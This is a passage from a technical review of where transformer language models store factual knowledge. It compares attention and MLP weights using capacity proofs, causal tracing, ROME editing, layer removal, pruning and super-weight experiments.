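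Nichani and colleagues apply this to a transformer with one block. Its input contains a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", hidden among unrelated tokens. They prove that the model can store the answers in either of two places:

- **In attention.** The queries and keys pick out the subject and the relation. The value and output matrices turn each of them into a mixture of all the answers it fits. "France" supports Paris and the French president, and "capital" supports Paris, Rome and every other capital. Paris wins because it is the only answer with support from both.
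- **In the MLP.** Attention picks out the same two tokens but only adds their vectors together. The MLP turns the sum into the vector for Paris.

In both cases the number of weights has to grow only slightly faster than the number of facts. Nichani and colleagues also prove that no other method could do much better.

The proofs assume that each relation has its own set of answers. The attention version also needs a model wide enough for the number of relations and the number of answers per relation, and even the MLP version needs enough attention weights to find the subject and the relation. Within these limits, more weights of one kind could make up for fewer of the other in trained models. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, models with many different splits between attention and MLP weights learned nearly all 1,024 facts.

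*Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2025) is about arbitrary associations between a sequence of tokens and the next token, which have no subjects or relations to exploit. Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre prove that a single attention layer can store at least as many of these associations as the combined width of its heads plus the model width. With 20 heads of size 10 and a model width of 10, this minimum is 210 associations, although the layer has 8,000 weights. Trained models stored more than the minimum.

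In a small test with equal parameter counts, an attention-only model memorized more than a model with an MLP. Dana and colleagues attribute this to MLPs being harder to optimize. But in the biography experiments with 100 exposures, the models without MLPs did worse, so neither kind of weight learns facts faster in every setting.

### An MLP written by formula

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, show how to write facts directly into a gated MLP, without training it. Each fact links a key vector k, such as one for a book, to a value vector v, such as one for its author. The MLP is

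MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

where A, G and B are the up, gate and down matrices and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Fill A and G with random numbers.
2. For each fact, compute the hidden vector Ak ⊙ Gk.
3. Build B by adding up the product of v and this hidden vector over all facts.

The MLP's output for an input x is then approximately the sum of all the values, each weighted by (k·x)². The gate squares the overlap, which suppresses the wrong answers. An unrelated key that overlaps with the input by 0.1 gets a weight of only 0.01, while the matching key gets a weight of 1.

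For F facts with random keys and values, the correct answer beats every other by at least

1 − C√(F log F / (d·d_ff))

where C is a constant. The margin stays positive as long as the number of weights grows in proportion to F log F, which is the best possible rate. Going from a thousand facts to a million doubles the number of weights needed per fact.

The margin matters because attention never passes the MLP a perfect copy of the key. Garcia and colleagues found that an MLP that had stored every fact still gave wrong answers inside a transformer if its margins were too small.

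A refined version of their method, which fits the matrices to the particular facts, needed 10 to 104 times fewer weights than the MLP construction of Nichani and colleagues. It still needed 6 to 10 times more weights than a trained MLP, so training produces more compact solutions than any known formula. The original formula already reaches the best possible rate with a gated MLP, which suggests that gated MLPs did poorly after 100 exposures because they are hard to train rather than because they lack capacity.

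Garcia and colleagues also changed 10% of the facts in a one-block transformer that stored who wrote which books, by replacing its whole MLP. The edited model scored 0.999 on a combined measure of changing the right facts, leaving others alone and handling new wordings. The best existing editing method scored 0.550. But they had built this transformer around a single MLP that held all the facts, so swapping MLPs in an ordinary language model might not work.

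### Training a model around random MLPs

Another way to compare the two kinds of weights is to train only some of them. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small Llama-style models with some parts frozen at their random starting values. One version had frozen MLPs and another had frozen query and key matrices. In a third, each token combined information from the other tokens in fixed random proportions, regardless of what those tokens were.

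The models had two tasks. In the memorization task, they learned 262,144 random associations, each with one of 512 possible answers, so each answer held 9 bits of information. In the retrieval task, the prompt listed up to 30 new pairs and then repeated one key, and the model had to give the matching value. The pairs changed every time, so there was nothing to memorize.

| What stayed random | Trained parameters | Associations memorized | Bits per trained parameter | Retrieval from the prompt |
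|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| MLPs | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |
| Queries and keys | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 | 97% |
| The whole attention pattern | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 | 11% |

(The paper's text swaps the bits per parameter of the second and third models. The accuracies and parameter counts in its table reproduce the figures given here. The fully trained model memorized everything, so its true capacity may be above 2.98.)

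Memorization suffered most when the MLPs could not be trained, while retrieval was unaffected. Retrieval failed only when the attention pattern could not vary with the tokens. Even random queries and keys were nearly good enough, because the patterns they produce still depend on the text and the other weights can adapt to them.

However, 1.13 bits per parameter is a poor measure of what attention weights can store. The published parameter counts exactly match a model with two blocks of width 128, gated MLPs with a hidden width of 512, and two vocabulary tables of 1,024 rows. When the MLPs are frozen, two thirds of the trainable parameters are in the vocabulary tables and only about 132,000 are in attention. If attention had stored everything this model memorized, it would have held 3.4 bits per weight. The tables probably stored some of it, but the experiment can't separate their share from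 attention's.

Freezing the queries and keys, which have only 8% of the model's parameters, also made the model memorize 31% fewer associations. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLPs contribute most to memorization but that attention and MLPs work together. This makes it harder to assign each stored fact to one or the other.

### Stored and active weights

In a mixture of experts, the number of facts a model can store depends mainly on its stored weights. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each MLP in the GPT-2 design with 32 experts of hidden width d and routed each token to one of them. An expert has 2d² weights, so a block stores 64d² in experts and 4d² in attention but uses 6d² per token, or 8.8% of the total. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, capacity per stored parameter was only 1.3 times lower than in the original dense model, though it should have been about 11 times lower if capacity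 depended on active weights.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) also interprets this result as evidence that knowledge depends on stored weights. It suggests that the extra stored weights may be why the mixtures of experts it tested kept more knowledge under heavy compression, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not compress any mixtures of experts.

Reasoning seems to depend more on active weights. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained dense models and mixtures of experts on two artificial tasks. The first was to memorize a phone book. The size of the largest phone book a model could learn depended on its stored weights, even when each token used only 2 of 64 experts. One mixture with 42 million active weights did better than a dense model with ten times as many. The second task was to find the shortest path between two points in a network the model had not seen before. Accuracy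 on this task depended mostly on active weights, and adding experts helped little.

They found a similar pattern after training models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Dense models and mixtures of experts with the same number of stored weights scored similarly on five tests of world knowledge, but the mixtures did worse on tests of common sense and mathematics.

Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a one-layer model needs a certain width to solve some path-finding problems, and that no number of narrower experts can replace that width. A dense model with the same total number of weights can be wide enough. This result doesn't directly apply to models with many layers, which can solve a problem in several steps.

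The reasoning results have two limitations. The researchers increased active weights by widening the models, which also enlarged attention, so the gains may not come from larger active MLPs. A dense model of the same stored size also does far more computation per token, which gave it a large advantage. When Jelassi and colleagues instead compared models that predicted text equally well, the mixtures of experts reasoned about as well as the dense models and knew more facts.

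Knowledge and reasoning are also not fully separate in practice, since Cheng and colleagues' lookup table helped more with reasoning puzzles than with factual recall.

### Evidence from large open models

Much larger models show the same pattern for knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions ranging from well-known facts to very obscure ones, such as the year a little-known institution was founded. On the 1,311 questions left after ambiguous ones were removed, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

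For the 41 mixture-of-experts models among them, the number of stored weights explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, and the number of active weights explained 41%. However, models with more stored weights usually have more active ones too, and they may also have had more or better training text.

The choice of questions may also slightly favor stored weights. Li sorted the questions by difficulty using a series of reference models, ordered mainly by total size, and dropped those that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one did not. This could remove questions that a dense model answered correctly and a larger mixture of experts did not.

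Li also found that newer models of the same size knew hardly any more facts than older ones. Among 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points per month, a change indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had improved as fast as performance on reasoning benchmarks, the rise would have been about 1.3 points. This makes sense if better training can teach a more compact method for solving problems, while an arbitrary fact such as a founding year takes up the same space however good the training is.

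### When the number of weights determines where facts are

When a model is filled to capacity, the number of weights in each part limits how many facts that part can hold. In the 32-expert model, each block has 68d² weights and stores about 1.5 bits per weight, or about 105d² bits. Attention could hold only 8d² of those bits at 2 bits per weight, so the experts would have to hold more than nine tenths. In a dense model of GPT-2's design, also filled to capacity, attention could hold about a third of the facts. These estimates assume that attention weights store no more when MLPs are present than they do alone.

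A model with spare capacity could store its facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per weight, GPT-3's 58 billion attention weights could hold 116 billion bits. DeepSeek-V3's attention weights could hold 23 billion, even though they are only 1.7% of its stored weights. Neither model is likely to have learned its facts that efficiently, and attention weights are also needed for other computations, but a small share of a model's weights can still hold a very large number of facts.

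It isn't clear how full such models are. Factual accuracy rises steadily with size, perhaps because smaller models run out of room, but Li also cites research in which larger models learned facts more effectively from the same text. A large model may therefore store more rare facts because it learns them from fewer repetitions, even if the smaller model still had space for them. To find where a trained model stores a particular fact, researchers have to trace it inside that model.

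## What happens when parts of a trained model are removed or edited

Tracing experiments suggest that the MLPs in a model's middle layers retrieve facts about a subject. But editing layers where tracing finds little can also change a fact. Removal experiments give conflicting results on whether a model loses more without attention or without MLPs. Some of the most damaging removals affect only a tiny fraction of the weights, such as one number in an MLP matrix or one attention head.

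### MLPs as key-value memories

The large MLP share was itself a reason to study MLPs. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noted that most research had examined attention, although it has only a third of a typical transformer's parameters. They wrote the plain MLP as a sum over its hidden units:

MLP(x) = Σ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Each key kᵢ is the set of d weights in the up matrix that feeds one hidden unit, and its value vᵢ is the set of d weights in the down matrix that multiplies that unit's output. The better the token's vector x matches a key, the more of that key's value the MLP adds to its output. With ReLU, a dot product of 2 between x and kᵢ adds 2vᵢ, and a dot product of −1 adds nothing.

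This is the same calculation in different notation, so it applies even to an untrained MLP. To find out what a trained one had learned, Geva and colleagues took a model with 16 blocks of width 1,024 and sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys. For each key, they found the 25 training passages that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly in wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

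The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues compared each value's top token with the token that followed the passage best matching its key. The two were almost never the same in the lower ten layers, and were the same up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but most values did not predict the next token in this simple way. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single value. A fact is therefore unlikely to be stored in one key and one value.

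Ye and colleagues tested the idea on newer models, including ones with gated MLPs. They found the MLPs' own features about as interpretable as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's internal vectors into readable parts. But readable features are weak evidence of stored knowledge. In a test of how well a few features predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment, the MLP features of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.876 and those of a randomly initialized transformer scored 0.837.

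None of these results depends on the MLPs having two thirds of the weights, and an experiment on MLPs alone cannot show that attention stores less than they do.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, compared attention with MLPs using a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

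1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

The increase in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs measures how much that vector matters.

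The researchers did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the answer.

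In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a token's vector but held that token's MLP outputs in later layers at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring those in higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt.

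This is good evidence that the middle MLPs take part in recall. But the 6.6 and 1.6 points measure the effect of restoring outputs at one token, and attention has its main effect at another, so they don't measure how GPT-2 XL divides its stored facts between MLPs and attention.

### Writing a new fact into one matrix

Meng and colleagues then tested their explanation by changing facts. Their method, ROME, edits the down matrix of one MLP, treating it as a store of pairs like the matrix of countries and capitals described earlier. In GPT-2 XL this matrix has 6,400 × 1,600 weights, or 0.7% of the model. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME does the following:

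1. It finds the key, the MLP's hidden vector at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several random lead-in texts.
2. It searches for a value, an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its idea of what the Space Needle is.
3. It changes the matrix W so that the key k now produces this value: W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

Here Λ is proportional to the gap between the new output and the old one, and C describes which hidden vectors are common in ordinary text. If C were left out and keys had length 1, another input whose key had a dot product of 0.1 with k would get a tenth of the change. Including C reduces the edit's effect on the outputs for common inputs.

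In a test with 10,000 facts, a model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited prompt alone is weak evidence of how the model stores facts. Meng and colleagues relied more on a harder test with false facts, where ROME's edits held up under new wordings and left other subjects unchanged, while competing methods did only one or the other.

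ROME's mathematics also works for any matrix, in an MLP or not. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to three kinds of matrices in Mamba-2.8b, a model without attention layers.

### Do edits work best where tracing finds the fact?

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that layer should work better than editing others. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J already predicted correctly. Earlier work had edited layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

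The researchers edited each fact at several layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact and layer. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13).

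These figures slightly overstate the case. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at the last layer.

But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Success varied more in these experiments, and the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. They added the most in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the correct answer despite noise in the subject. A lack of variation can't easily explain all of these results.

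Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where information about a fact is present while the model runs, rather than where a change would best alter the answer. Each layer adds to the token's vector, so a strong edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so.

That is close to the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. The two groups therefore disagree less about where facts are stored than about whether a successful edit confirms the location found by tracing. Hase and colleagues have the better argument, because an edit that works in almost any layer can't show which layer stores the fact. They traced and edited only MLPs, however, so their result doesn't show that facts are stored in attention rather than in MLPs.

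### Removing whole layers

Removing layers from a trained model tests what it depends on. *What Matters in Transformers?* (2024) reports that Llama-2-70B ran 48.4% faster without half of its attention layers, while its performance fell by only 2.4%. Llama-2-13B kept 90% of its MMLU score without 31 of its 80 attention and MLP layers.

*Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the later journal version. Llama-3-70B was 43.4% faster and did 1.8% worse without half of its attention layers. Removing MLPs severely damaged performance because the model could no longer distinguish well between tokens.

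Half of Llama 3 70B's attention layers hold about 9% of its non-embedding weights, and half of its MLPs hold 41%, so comparing the two removals doesn't by itself show that MLPs matter more. The researchers also chose layers to remove by how similar the tokens' vectors were before and after each one, so the attention layers they removed were those that changed the vectors least.

He and colleagues found the same redundancy in attention layers with random starting weights, so it does not come only from training. They attribute it partly to attention outputs being small. Averaging probably helps make these outputs small, because the average of four unrelated vectors of equal length is about half as long as each vector.

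The result also depends on model size. *DeltaLLM* (2025) repeated the method on the much smaller Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.2, and Phi 3.5 lost considerably more performance than the 70-billion-parameter model had. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) chose layers differently and could remove about 12 of the 32 attention layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B before accuracy suffered.

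Upper attention layers may be easier to remove because the lower layers have already gathered the information, which is the reasoning behind ShishuLM's design. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024), researchers replaced the internal vectors of some tokens with vectors from a different prompt. When they did this in the lower two thirds of the model, the answer changed to fit the new vectors. When they did it in the upper third, the model still answered the original question. Removing attention from the top 30% of layers had little effect in some cases but not all.

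For some tasks, removing attention layers does more damage than removing MLPs. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) examined language models retrained for search, which turn each document into a single vector. If that vector comes from the document's last token, the model needs attention to bring information from the rest of the document to that token. Removing some attention layers left such a model unable to distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones, but removing some MLPs largely preserved this ability. Models that average the vectors of all tokens were less affected by the loss of attention layers.

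### One MLP for every layer

Pires, Lopes and colleagues (2023) found in *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* that MLPs were the more redundant part of translation models. They used the larger of the original transformer designs, with six encoder and six decoder blocks of width 1,024, and trained versions in which several blocks shared one MLP or had none. The table gives results for English-to-German translation.

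| Design | All weights | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| A separate MLP in every block | 228 million | 35.6 |
| One MLP for the encoder, one for the decoder | 144 million | 34.7 |
| One MLP for all 12 blocks | 136 million | 34.5 |
| No MLPs in the decoder | 178 million | 35.2 |
| No MLPs at all | 127 million | 33.5 |
| One MLP for the encoder, none in the decoder | 136 million | 35.3 |
| The same, with the MLP 12 times as wide | 228 million | 36.5 |

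Using one MLP throughout the encoder and none in the decoder removed 40% of the weights and lowered the score by only 0.3 points. Sharing attention weights between layers did much more damage. (Pires and colleagues put the MLP share of the non-embedding weights at about two thirds, but in this design it is 57%.)

The wide MLP made the model better than the original at the same size, but the encoder does 12 times as much MLP computation per token because all six of its blocks use the whole wide MLP. The model was still 24% faster at translating one sentence at a time, because the encoder processes the whole source sentence at once, while the decoder, which writes one token at a time, no longer has MLPs.

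### How both parts can be redundant

The translation and Llama results are compatible because the models were reduced at different stages. Pires et al. trained each model in its reduced form, so the remaining weights could learn to do the work of the missing ones, just as the models trained without MLPs still stored facts. He et al. removed layers from finished models, whose other layers had learned to depend on the removed ones.

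Even within one trained model, attention and MLPs can be redundant with each other. Suppose a model answers "Paris" whenever its score for Paris is higher than its score for Rome, and an attention layer and an MLP each add 2 points to Paris's lead. Removing either layer leaves a lead of 2, so the answer stays the same, but removing both leaves no lead. Each layer therefore seems unnecessary when tested alone, although together they produce the whole lead.

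### Influence per weight

Because attention layers and MLPs differ so much in size, it is useful to compare them weight for weight. Ai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *NIRVANA*, estimate how much the model's output would change if they set a weight to zero:

influence = |gradient × weight|

The gradient is how fast the output changes as the weight changes. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 has an influence of 0.1, while a weight of 5 with a gradient of 0.001 has an influence of 0.005. Removing half of Llama-3.1-8B, with weight size alone determining what to remove, raised perplexity from 8.5 to about a million. The full method raised it to 49.

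The method adds up the influence of the weights in each attention head and each hidden MLP unit, then removes the heads and units with the lowest totals. A separate number, γ, sets the ratio between the share of MLP weights removed and the share of attention weights removed. Ai and colleagues derive γ from the expected influence of each part, and for Llama-3.1-8B it is 3.36. Removing 20% of that model's non-embedding weights therefore means removing about 23% of its MLP weights and 7% of its attention weights.

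If the ratio measures influence per weight, an average attention weight has 3.36 times the influence of an average MLP weight. But the model has 4.2 times as many MLP weights as attention weights, so the MLPs would still have 56% of the total influence, well below their 81% share of the non-embedding weights.

Protecting attention in this way helped. With half of the weights removed, perplexity was 49 at the chosen ratio and 102 when the method removed both kinds at the same rate. The ratio of 3.36 may not apply to other designs, because Llama-3.1-8B has unusually few attention weights.

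The formula is also reliable only for small changes. It treats each weight's effect as linear and ignores what happens when many weights are removed together, as in the example of Paris and Rome.

Ai and colleagues report that removing only attention heads caused a collapse even at moderate levels of pruning, which seems to conflict with the ease of dropping attention layers. How they measure pruning may explain the difference. Shrinking Llama-3.1-8B from 8.03 to 7.2 billion weights by removing only attention cuts 10% of its total weights but 62% of its attention weights. He and colleagues removed half of the attention, and they removed whole layers that contributed little.

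### One weight in Llama-7B

Some individual weights matter far more than the average. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight from Llama-7B makes it produce gibberish. That weight is in the down matrix of an early MLP.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the one weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
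| Without 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

The 7,000 other weights include some larger than the critical one. Yu and colleagues found between one and six such "super weights" in each model they list, always in the down matrix of an MLP and usually in an early layer.

The gate and up matrices produce a large number in the MLP's hidden layer, and the super weight turns it into a huge one in the token's vector. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, this huge number persists through the rest of the model. Removing the super weight shrinks the number by 75%, and common words and punctuation then become too likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

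Removing the weight but putting the huge number back recovered about 42% of the model's lost accuracy, so the loss of that number explains only part of the damage.

The weight almost certainly doesn't store what the model knows about winter. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al.) found that such huge numbers stay nearly the same whatever the input, so they act as constants that the rest of the model relies on. *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* (Qiu) argues that they set the scale of everything else. Normalization divides a vector by its overall size, so one very large entry makes all the others smaller. A vector of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. With a third entry of 100, the first two become about 0.03 and 0.04. If that third entry disappeared, later layers would get much larger numbers than they learned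 to work with.

Mixture-of-experts models show a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial in many open models.

### One attention head and 64 memorized passages

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for attention in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They studied Pythia, a family of models with public training data and saved copies from throughout training. For each model, they sampled 64 passages that it had memorized. A passage counted as memorized if the model, given the first 32 tokens, could reproduce the next 32 exactly. Half of the passages had appeared more than five times in the training text, and half five times or fewer.

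The researchers first measured where the models learned these passages. They compared the weight changes from training on a passage with the direction that would help the model recite it. The two agreed most strongly in the MLPs and in the lower layers.

They then zeroed the weights with the greatest measured influence on memorization, excluding the embeddings. Zeroing a tiny fraction of Pythia-1B's weights stopped the recitation and had little effect on the model's predictions for other text. Most of those weights were in attention. Eichin and colleagues could remove the memorization from models with up to 1 billion parameters by intervening on a single attention head. A head in Pythia-1B has about 2.1 million weights, or 0.2% of the model.

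The learning was most concentrated in the MLPs, but the most effective removals were in attention. The head may do something needed to recite any memorized passage, such as using the earlier tokens to find the next one, while other weights store the passages. The researchers also describe a shared mechanism for memorization in a first-layer head, which fits this explanation better than the idea that one head stores all the text. They found no single head with this effect in the larger models.

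### Why damage does not locate a function

A part can be necessary for a task without storing anything specific to it. Cutting a lamp's power cord turns off the lamp, but the cord does not produce the light. The super weight seems to be such a part, and the attention head may be another.

Damage can also spread far beyond the part that researchers change. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced eight neighboring rows, chosen at random from one MLP matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters, with noise 200 times as strong as the normal variation between weights. The model then solved none of 64 test problems and produced loops or broken text. The noise corrupted the vectors that later layers had to use, so the failure does not show that those eight rows contained the model's ability to solve problems.

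Setting a part to zero is gentler but carries the same risk, as in the experiment that switched off Engram's lookup tables.

A lack of damage is just as hard to interpret, because the same weights can matter for some inputs and not for others. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) describes such a case in Gemma-4, which processes images and text. Setting the MLP outputs of layers 19 to 21 to zero at image tokens raised the loss only from 0.653 to 0.697. Doing the same at text tokens raised it to 1.331. In layers 28 to 30, removing the MLP outputs at image tokens lowered the loss slightly. The paper notes that these results come from a single task and do not show that the MLPs are unused in general.

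Removing a random set of weights for comparison makes these experiments more informative. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) identifies small sets of weights in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 large that predict the next token from the current one alone. Removing such a set badly damaged the models' writing, while removing equally many random weights, distributed in the same way across the model, had little or no noticeable effect. The number and distribution of the removed weights therefore can't explain the damage on their own. The comparison does not show that predicting the next token from the current one is all these weights do.
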